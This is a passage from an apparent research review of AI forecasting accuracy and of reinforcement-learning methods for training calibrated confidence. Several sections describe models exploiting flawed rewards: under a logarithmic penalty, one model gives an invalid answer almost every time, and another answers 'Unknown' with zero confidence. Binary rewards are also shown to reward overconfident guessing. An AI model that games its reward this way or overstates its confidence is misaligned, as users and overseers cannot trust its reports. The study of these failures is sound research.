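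The complaint about working alone is strong, since Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. The age of the forecasts matters mainly because the two sides answered different questions, so the result depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The point about databases is weaker, because using a database to resolve a question easily doesn't make the outcome easy to predict.

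The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. No results from it had appeared by 5 December.

### Metaculus's tournaments

Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving bots and professional forecasters the same new questions each season, in a series called FutureEval. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament. Ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes without seeing what the professionals had said. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, then combined each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median.

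If the bot team gave probability $b$ to what actually happened and the professionals gave it $h$, the bots' score on that question is

$$100 \ln\frac{b}{h}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots gave the actual outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots score −22. The last column of the table converts each season's average back into a typical ratio of the two probabilities.

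| Season | Bots' average score | Professionals significantly better? | Bots' probability for the outcome, relative to the professionals' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 99.7% |

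Nearly all of the improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. The further change in summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The spring result is also somewhat uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals may have given the outcomes anywhere from about 5% more probability than the bots did to about 2% less.

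These tournaments meet most of Good Judgment's objections, because the human forecasts were new and the forecasters could talk to one another. In July, Good Judgment had itself cited Metaculus's professionals as leading by a large margin, which was true of the seasons published by then. The spring questions all resolved within about five months, so they show little about longer forecasts.

Individual bots did worse than the bot team. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Combining ten good bots probably cancelled out some of their errors, but adding weak ones undid the benefit, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Most users consult one model, so the individual results are closer to their situation.

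Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these tournaments, but he still regards the results as closer to exhibition matches than to a strict test.

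Nobody knows how much further forecasts can improve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that the remaining error is mostly irreducible, which would mean that good forecasters are already near the lowest Brier score anyone can expect. Parity between models and humans in 2026 fits their view, but it would also occur if models were still improving and on course to surpass humans.

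### How much of the accuracy comes from market prices

ForecastBench's main ranking allows any method, and its market questions come with a recent market price. In 2025, GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions, largely by repeating these prices. Bastani and colleagues found that year that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and typically differed from them by half a percentage point.

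The most detailed study of this problem is Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, which uses 423,396 resolved forecasts to ask how forecasters compare with the price itself. ForecastBench publishes its scores as a Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. For market questions it is

$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{C + B_f - B_m}\right)$$

Here $B_f$ is the forecaster's Brier score, $B_m$ is the market price's Brier score on the same questions, and $C$ is the market's average score on all resolved market questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, so their index was about 75.6.

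| Forecasts on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Always answering 50% would score about 50, and the test models did barely better than that without the price. With the price, they did worse than they would have by copying it, so their adjustments made the forecasts less accurate on balance.

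Dominus then tested 527 entries separately. With so many tests, some entries would appear to beat the market by luck, so he applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

The count of 442 makes forecasters look slightly worse than they were. Dominus says the comparison is with the price that forecasters saw, but the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts were due, and the price in the prompt was ten days older. The newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so a forecaster who copied the price in the prompt would also tend to fall short. On the published ranking, which has fewer entries, 88% scored no better than the newer price and 75% no better than the older one, so most forecasters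 still failed to beat the price they had been shown.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market. Tested alone, each would pass a significance test, with p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers it fair to test these two without the correction because others had singled them out before his analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start as its human standard. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had named because it ranked high on many of the same forecasts, so a lucky run could explain both its ranking and its low p-value.

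A high score on market questions is therefore poor evidence of a model's own judgement unless the model beats the market price. The leading systems may still be able to forecast without a price. The test models that scored 51.5 had no search tools, and a forecast close to the market price isn't necessarily copied from it. Half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any two sensible forecasters will nearly agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

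A Financial Times test, summarised by Good Judgment, had a similar result. An AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards and matched the market's performance. Its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 cut, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. One correct forecast can't justify that 100%.

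Comparing indexes from different dates can also mislead. In April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters an index of 80.3 on market questions, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and had not changed. The newer questions in the pool had been harder for the markets, which raised $C$ and lowered everyone's index.

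### Calibration in KalshiBench

All of these scores mix calibration with discrimination, so a system can match the superforecasters and still be overconfident. *Evaluating Epistemic Calibration via Prediction Markets* (Nel, December 2025) measured calibration separately. Its test, KalshiBench, used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025, after the training cutoffs of all five models. Nel gave the models each question with its resolution rules and asked for a yes-or-no answer, then for their confidence that the answer was "yes".

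| Model | Accuracy | Reported ECE | Average confidence in its own answer | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 73.7% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 79.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 0.395 | 80.1% | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 81.7% | 16.0 points |

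Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The conclusion about overconfidence holds, but the larger calibration errors Nel reports are probably exaggerated. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet it gave a number below 50% only once. When a model answers "no" and writes "95", the number is almost certainly its confidence in "no", but the scoring counted it as a 95% chance of "yes". Three other models seem to have made the same mistake less often. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly gave the probability of "yes", as instructed, which may explain much of its lead.

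The last column avoids this problem by comparing a model's confidence in the answer it chose with how often it was right. By that measure, the models were 4.5 to 16 points too confident. The true errors could be larger, because overconfidence on some questions and underconfidence on others cancel out in an average.

Claude's most extreme forecasts were its least reliable. It gave 56 events a probability below about 10% or above about 90%, with an average confidence of 95%. Only 43 (77%) turned out as it predicted.

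The claim about reasoning is harder to defend. GPT-5.2 differs from the other models in many ways besides how long it reasons, and its reported error depends heavily on the misread instruction. Metaculus ran a better comparison in spring 2026, testing eight models in both a standard version and one with more reasoning. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, though the pairs all answered the same questions and so aren't fully independent. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors heavily, so more reasoning could have harmed calibration only if it improved discrimination by more.

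Comparable calibration figures for the leading systems of 2026 are scarce. Sarfati and colleagues measured a much smaller model, and Aggarwal tested an exceptionally unpredictable subject, so neither result shows how well calibrated a system like Cassi's is on ordinary questions. De Neufville, who works with such systems, wrote in August that they were still sometimes overconfident in their reasoning and sometimes misapplied probability.

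### Differences between subjects

A model's average can hide large differences between subjects. KalshiBench reports Claude Opus 4.5's results by category. The table compares them with two simple strategies: always answering "no" and always giving the category's base rate.

| Subject | Questions | Claude's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "no" | Claude's Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
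|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47 | 78.7% | 63.8% | 0.187 | 0.231 |
| Sports | 83 | 75.9% | 65.1% | 0.193 | 0.227 |
| Elections | 24 | 75.0% | 79.2% | 0.172 | 0.165 |
| Mentions | 19 | 52.6% | 63.2% | 0.357 | 0.233 |
| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 36.4% | 72.7% | 0.240 | 0.198 |

Claude was about equally accurate on sports and election questions. On sports, it clearly did better than simple strategies such as always answering "no". On elections, that strategy would have done slightly better than Claude, because few of the questions resolved as "yes".

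Claude did worst on cryptocurrency and "mentions" questions, but in different ways. It was wrong about most of the cryptocurrency questions, but its Brier score was close to the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, so its probabilities must mostly have been cautious. On "mentions" questions, which ask whether somebody will use a particular word or phrase, for example in a speech, its score of 0.357 means that it was often confident and wrong. The cryptocurrency forecasts would have harmed a user less, although more of them were wrong. These patterns are only suggestive because each of the last three categories had just 11 to 24 questions. The base rates also use hindsight that no forecaster had.

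The format of a question may matter too. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the bot team lost to the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but beat them on numeric questions (+3.47). A year earlier, the bot team had lost on all three formats. Metaculus warns that these samples are also small.

Astral Codex Ten judged in July 2026 that the best bots were very slightly better than the best people in finance and very slightly worse in everything else. In one finance tournament on Metaculus, a bot from Preseen beat every human competitor. Aggarwal's results on share prices are consistent with this, because his models could not collect evidence beyond a fixed set of figures, while Preseen's bot could do hours of research in minutes. De Neufville thinks this ability is the main advantage of AI forecasters. For a question about an election in Ethiopia,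 for example, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have done unusually badly at predicting the progress of AI itself. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September. Williams reported in November that Levent Alpöge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude.

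A single miss can't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but it does count as evidence. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that these forecasters' 5% events happen 5% of the time, and gives a 10% chance to the possibility that they happen 25% of the time. After one such event happens, the reader's confidence in the forecasters should fall to

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.25} = 64\%$$

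This calculation is valid only if the reader chose the question before knowing the answer. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 200 events a 5% chance, about ten will happen, and those are the ones people will remember and write about.

Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence than one striking case. Todd compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054.

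Todd's own forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027.

These misses are correlated. Todd attributes many of his own to expecting the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again. Anyone who expected that would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and length of tasks all at once. The misses show that forecasters had a bias about AI progress, but they are weak evidence of how well calibrated the same forecasters are on elections or inflation. Not every forecast about AI erred in this direction. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far, and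 Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 includes some that overshot.

Favoring the status quo, a habit that makes forecasters accurate elsewhere, may have contributed to the bias. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells models to give the status quo extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. About two thirds of Metaculus questions resolve as "no", so this is sound advice for most of them. But it could mislead a model about a field that has recently been changing rapidly, particularly if the model's information ends months before the forecast.

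A correct forecast about mathematics can look absurd to someone who doesn't know its resolution rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 40% chance by 2030. Under the question's rules, a problem counted as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepted the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so a proof published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028.

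Mayland's 2% is therefore almost no evidence of how capable he expected AI to be, and he will probably get a nearly perfect Brier score for it. Alexander treats the 5% forecast as a failure, so that question's resolution rule was presumably looser, but he doesn't quote the rule. If it also required the Clay institute's acceptance, the question will resolve as "no", and 5% was too high.

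## Training calibration on questions with known answers

All five models tested in KalshiBench were overconfident, and one likely cause is the way developers train models to reason. Most attempts to correct overconfidence use knowledge questions, because software can check hundreds of thousands of answers against a key without waiting for events to happen.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

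In reinforcement learning, a model answers each training question several times, and software gives each answer a score, called a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

Like most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, this reward favours guessing over "I don't know". A lucky guess scores as high as an answer the model knew, and a wrong guess scores no lower than abstaining. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model isn't penalised for saying it is "99% sure" of a wrong guess.

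*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics. On problems from the AIME, an American school competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% during training. Its accuracy improved by less, and the paper's measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

A model can earn the highest reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response, but it would earn just as much by spreading its probability over several correct responses. Ma and colleagues argue from the first case that overconfidence follows mathematically, which overstates their proof, because the reward allows extreme confidence but doesn't require it.

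### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a small change called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.99 |
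| Right | 10% | 0.19 |
| Wrong | 10% | −0.01 |
| Wrong | 90% | −0.81 |

A model might seem able to exploit this by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, which carries no penalty. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence is honest. The remaining term, $p^2$, is highest for the most likely answer. If Tallinn has a 40% chance of being the birthplace and Pärnu 30%, then with honest confidence, answering "Tallinn" earns 0.16 on average, "Pärnu" earns 0.09, and an answer with no chance of being correct earns 0.

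The logarithmic score is also proper, but this result fails for it because its penalty has no limit. If a model gives an answer a 1% chance and the answer turns out right, the logarithmic penalty is 4.6, far more than the 1 point for being right, so a wrong answer would have scored higher. An answer with a 40% chance of being right, reported at 40% confidence, scores −0.27 on average, while an absurd answer reported at 0% confidence scores 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it can't outweigh the point for a right answer.

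Damani and colleagues tested the Brier and logarithmic penalties on a lottery with five possible results. The model was given up to five earlier draws and had to predict the next one, but it could also give an invalid answer. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but made no correct predictions.

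Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found similar failures on ordinary questions. They doubled the Brier penalty, so that an answer with honestly stated confidence gets a negative reward on average if its chance of being right is below 50%. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way got almost nothing right on one set of mathematics problems, whereas the same model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored between 39% and 53%, depending on difficulty. On questions about short texts, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The questions the model stopped trying to answer were mostly ones it was likely to get wrong, and it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

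A bad incentive doesn't always reduce accuracy much. The doubled penalty barely affected accuracy on another set of mathematics problems, and Damani and colleagues' logarithmic version lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on factual questions. Tan and colleagues saw no such collapse with RLCR's own penalty.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on complete HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

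| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary training produced a model with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, the same as that of a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims certainty. The trained model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) fixed most of this but lowered accuracy by about one point.

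Training improved calibration on unfamiliar datasets, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.21, too high for a user to take a stated 80% at face value. The averages also include some scores that are good by coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was about 90% accurate, the ordinarily trained model looked well calibrated only because it gave 85% to 100% confidence on every question.

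The reward improved calibration more than instructions did. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without such an analysis. The benefit was smaller for Qwen3-8B, where RLCR reached 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 for ordinary training. Guo and colleagues used the same reward written in a different form, and their model's ECE on factual questions fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

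RLCR still encourages guessing, because any answer with some chance of being right gets a higher reward on average than no answer. A developer can hide answers below a chosen confidence level after training. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model without enough information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence.

### Whether the source of the doubt matters

Damani and colleagues remark that their theorem doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The proof uses only the chance that an answer is right, so it applies equally to a forgotten birthplace and to the next draw of a lottery. As far as incentives go, one reward can therefore serve knowledge questions and future questions alike. (Researchers have also applied it to news events.)

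A habit that an incentive teaches on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Apart from the lottery, Damani and colleagues tested RLCR only on questions with recorded answers. Hager, Zeng and Andrews tested a related transfer in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), using probes, which are small classifiers that estimate confidence from a model's activations. Training probes on ambiguous or unanswerable questions didn't make them better at recognising when a model lacked knowledge. A forecaster trained on trivia would need the opposite transfer, which may work better, but this needs testing.

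### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Developers can also train a model to abstain, most simply by example. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies a method called R-Tuning by finding questions the model gets wrong, replacing the correct answers with "I don't know" and training the model on the result.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with the threshold fixed at 50%. *TIAR* (2026) points out that abstaining then has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%, so the rewards don't train the model to distinguish 55% from 95%. Damani and colleagues trained a model with an equivalent set of rewards, then asked it to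 state its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, only a little better than after ordinary training.

*KARL* (2026) describes how a fixed reward for abstaining can also stop a model from learning. The usual algorithm compares several replies to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the algorithm reinforces abstaining. Eventually every reply in a group is "I don't know", so all the rewards are equal and the model has no signal to learn from.

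*TIAR* bases the reward for abstaining on a question on how often the model's attempts to answer it succeed. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. *CalibraRL* (2026) also adapts the reward to the question, after finding that a model sometimes abstained on questions it usually got right when it did answer.

Other researchers let the user choose how cautious the model should be. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the prompt includes the penalty for a wrong answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) puts the required confidence in the prompt instead. It reports that this works and attributes earlier failures partly to unstable reward scales. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, for example, the penalty for an error is 99 times as large at a confidence threshold of 99% as at 50%. *Can Language Models Learn When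 to Abstain?* (2026) warns that published gains come from different data and training settings, so they don't show which method would help a particular model.

Training a model to abstain and training it to state its confidence turn out to be closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the RLCR reward by averaging answer-or-abstain rewards over many thresholds. Suppose software picks a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and shows an answer only if the stated confidence $q$ is at least $t$. A right answer that appears earns $2(1-t)$, a wrong one loses $2t$, and a hidden answer earns nothing. The average rewards for a right and a wrong answer are

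$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$$

RLCR uses these same rewards, so a developer can choose the threshold after training and set different thresholds for a quiz and a medical question.

### Training answers and confidence separately

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in a single reward makes the two goals conflict. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are right more often. Training for accuracy makes those responses more common, which raises average confidence even though calibration requires it to fall.

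The DCPO method uses one reward for correctness, which affects only the reasoning and the answer, and another for calibration, which affects only the stated confidence. The target for that confidence combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight attempts at the question that were right.

On five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, against 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR, so its advantage was mainly in accuracy. Ordinary training reached 60.4%, but this fell to 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence. Most of the accuracy gap between RLCR and ordinary training may therefore come from the model having to state its confidence.

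Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and the target. Suppose 40% of attempts at a question succeed and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 70% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. A model that can't tell which of its answers are right would earn the most reward by always giving 20%, the target for most of its answers, even though 40% of them are right. With squared distance, its best choice would be 40%.

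### Starting from confidence labels

Another weakness of RLCR is that it can lower a model's ECE without improving its discrimination, as happened on the training task when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues traced the weakness to the few high numbers that models usually write. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost always writes "95%" will rarely be rewarded for writing "40%", even when "40%" would earn more.

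To fix this, they first trained the model on labelled examples. They had it answer each question 50 times and gave each answer a confidence label halfway between the overall success rate and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers were right, the right ones got 70% and the wrong ones 20%, so the average label matched the 40% success rate. They then selected equal numbers of examples for each label, because 61% of the labels were exactly 0% or 100%. The model learned confidence from all of these examples but reasoning only from the right answers.

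| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | Discrimination, mathematics | Discrimination, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 | 72% | 66% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.32 | 0.52 | 73% | 64% |
| Confidence labels only | 0.14 | 0.25 | 80% | 61% |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 | 82% | 69% |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.32 | 78% | 68% |
| Confidence labels, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 | 86% | 71% |
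| Confidence labels, then DCPO | 0.10 | 0.17 | 85% | 73% |

Wang and colleagues tried five reinforcement learning methods, and all five worked best when they followed training on labels. Training on labels alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination outside mathematics. The comparison also casts doubt on DCPO's advantage in accuracy, since RLCR scored 65.3% on mathematics and DCPO scored 64.7%.

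Supervised examples can also teach unwanted habits. Damani and colleagues briefly trained a model on such examples before training it with RLCR on mathematics, and accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer to a non-mathematical question, then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

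### When the questions stop teaching doubt

Known answers make these methods practical because they are easy to collect, rarely change, and can be reused for every new model. A model can also attempt the same question 50 times, and the share of correct attempts gives a direct estimate of how confident it should be. This doesn't work for a yes-or-no question about the future, because 50 predictions of "yes" will all turn out right or all turn out wrong.

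The disadvantage of training on questions with known answers is that a model can learn the answers. Once it knows where a particular deputy mayor was born, it should be nearly 100% confident, and the question is no longer an example of justified doubt. If all its attempts are correct and confident, they receive nearly equal rewards, so reinforcement learning changes the model little. The model will still need to express doubt about other questions. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are inherently unanswerable.

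Hager and colleagues simulated this problem by training probes on 1,000 easy questions and testing them on harder ones. Each of their three models had answered more than 90% of the easy questions correctly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right only 24.7% of the time. A probe using its activations after each answer had a Brier score of 0.494, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored.

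The researchers improved the probes by training them on deliberately impaired models. They either switched off random parts of a model while it answered the easy questions (dropout) or trained it to forget some of what it knew. The probes learned to detect the resulting uncertainty, and the researchers then applied them to the unimpaired models. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 comparisons, and forgetting improved it in 10. With dropout, the Llama probe's score on GPQA fell to 0.227, a large improvement but still worse than the 0.186 it would have got by always stating the model's true success rate. Most of the improvement was in calibration. With dropout, discrimination got worse about as often as it got better.

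Damani and colleagues similarly keep questions uncertain by deleting paragraphs of evidence. The other option is to write harder questions, but these are expensive and don't stay hard for long. GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was designed to remain difficult, but leading models' accuracy on it rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year.

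## Training calibration on real-world outcomes

New events provide new forecasting questions every day, and a model can't have memorised the outcome of an event after its training cutoff, as it might have memorised the answer to a quiz question. A developer can ask the model to forecast such events, score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, and use the scores as rewards. But each event happens only once, and a single outcome is very little evidence of what the probability should have been.

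### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose a singer's true chance of cancelling a concert is 70%, and two models forecast 70% and 80%. If the singer cancels, their Brier penalties are 0.09 and 0.04, so the worse forecast gets the better score 70% of the time. If the concert goes ahead, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.64. The 80% forecast's average penalty is only 0.01 higher.

In general, if the true chance is $q$ and a forecast is off by $d$, the extra penalty averages $d^2$. It varies from question to question with a standard deviation of $2d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For the average extra penalty to reach two standard errors, an evaluator needs about this many independent questions:

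$$n = \frac{16\,q(1-q)}{d^2}$$

For the 10-point error above, that is about 340 questions. For a 5-point error it is about 1,340.

Repeated attempts don't help as they do with knowledge questions, because all forecasts of the same concert share a single outcome.

The noise also rewards bad reasoning. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian et al., 2026) gives the example of a model forecasting on 11 June 2026 whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model searched for his 2024 campaign positions and considered whether he would change his approach if elected, although he was already president. It answered 20%, and the question resolved as "no", so the forecast earns 0.96 out of 1 under the reward used in the model's training.

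Levy measured the damage in a setting where the right probability was known. He trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three different rewards. In the first, he scored the model's answer against the correct number. In the second, he treated the correct number as a percentage chance, randomly drew "yes" with that chance and "no" otherwise, and scored the model's answer against the draw. In the third, he rewarded only the correct format.

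After 512 examples, the model trained on correct numbers was right about 75% of the time. The model trained on random draws averaged about 65%, no better than the 67.5% of the model given no information about the answers. Results varied a lot between runs because they depended on the random draws.

Levy had similar trouble with real events. Models that he trained on the outcomes of resolved questions ended up answering 50% to every question. He had more success training on market prices, because a price can be a probability such as 63%, while an outcome is only "yes" or "no". On popular Polymarket questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average logarithmic penalty against the market's probabilities fell from 1.66 to 0.42, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.62. But this training rewards agreement with the market, so a model can't learn from it to correct the market's mistakes.

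### A flaw in the usual algorithm

In a note added in October 2026, Levy acknowledged that the training algorithm may have caused part of his difficulty. The original version of this algorithm, GRPO, takes each reply's reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of replies to the same question, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the division can change the probability a model learns to report, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

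Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts cluster closely around 70%. If the event happens, small differences between the forecasts barely change their Brier penalties. If it doesn't happen, the same differences change the penalties more than twice as much. These larger differences are what should restrain the model from raising its forecasts, and dividing by the standard deviation removes them. If $\sigma_{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{no}}$ are the standard deviations of the rewards after each outcome, the update pushes the model towards

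$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_{\text{yes}}}{q/\sigma_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)/\sigma_{\text{no}}}$$

Here the two standard deviations are in the ratio 0.3 to 0.7, so $\tilde q$ is about 84%, and training would make a perfectly calibrated model overconfident. Most of the recent forecasting studies avoid this problem by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation. When Ye and colleagues tested both versions, division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

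### Delay, related events and memorised outcomes

A model that forecasts the French election today can't receive its reward until the spring. Developers usually avoid the wait by training on events that happened after the model's training cutoff, as in a backtest. The supply of these events is limited, and they can't be reused for a newer model whose training data cover them, because that model would be rewarded for confidently recalling the news.

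A set of questions about related events is less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 1,000 questions come in 50 groups of 20, such as constituencies in the same election, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3. These questions provide about as much information about a forecaster's average error as 150 unrelated ones, which is too few to detect the 10-point error in the singer example.

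### OpenForecaster

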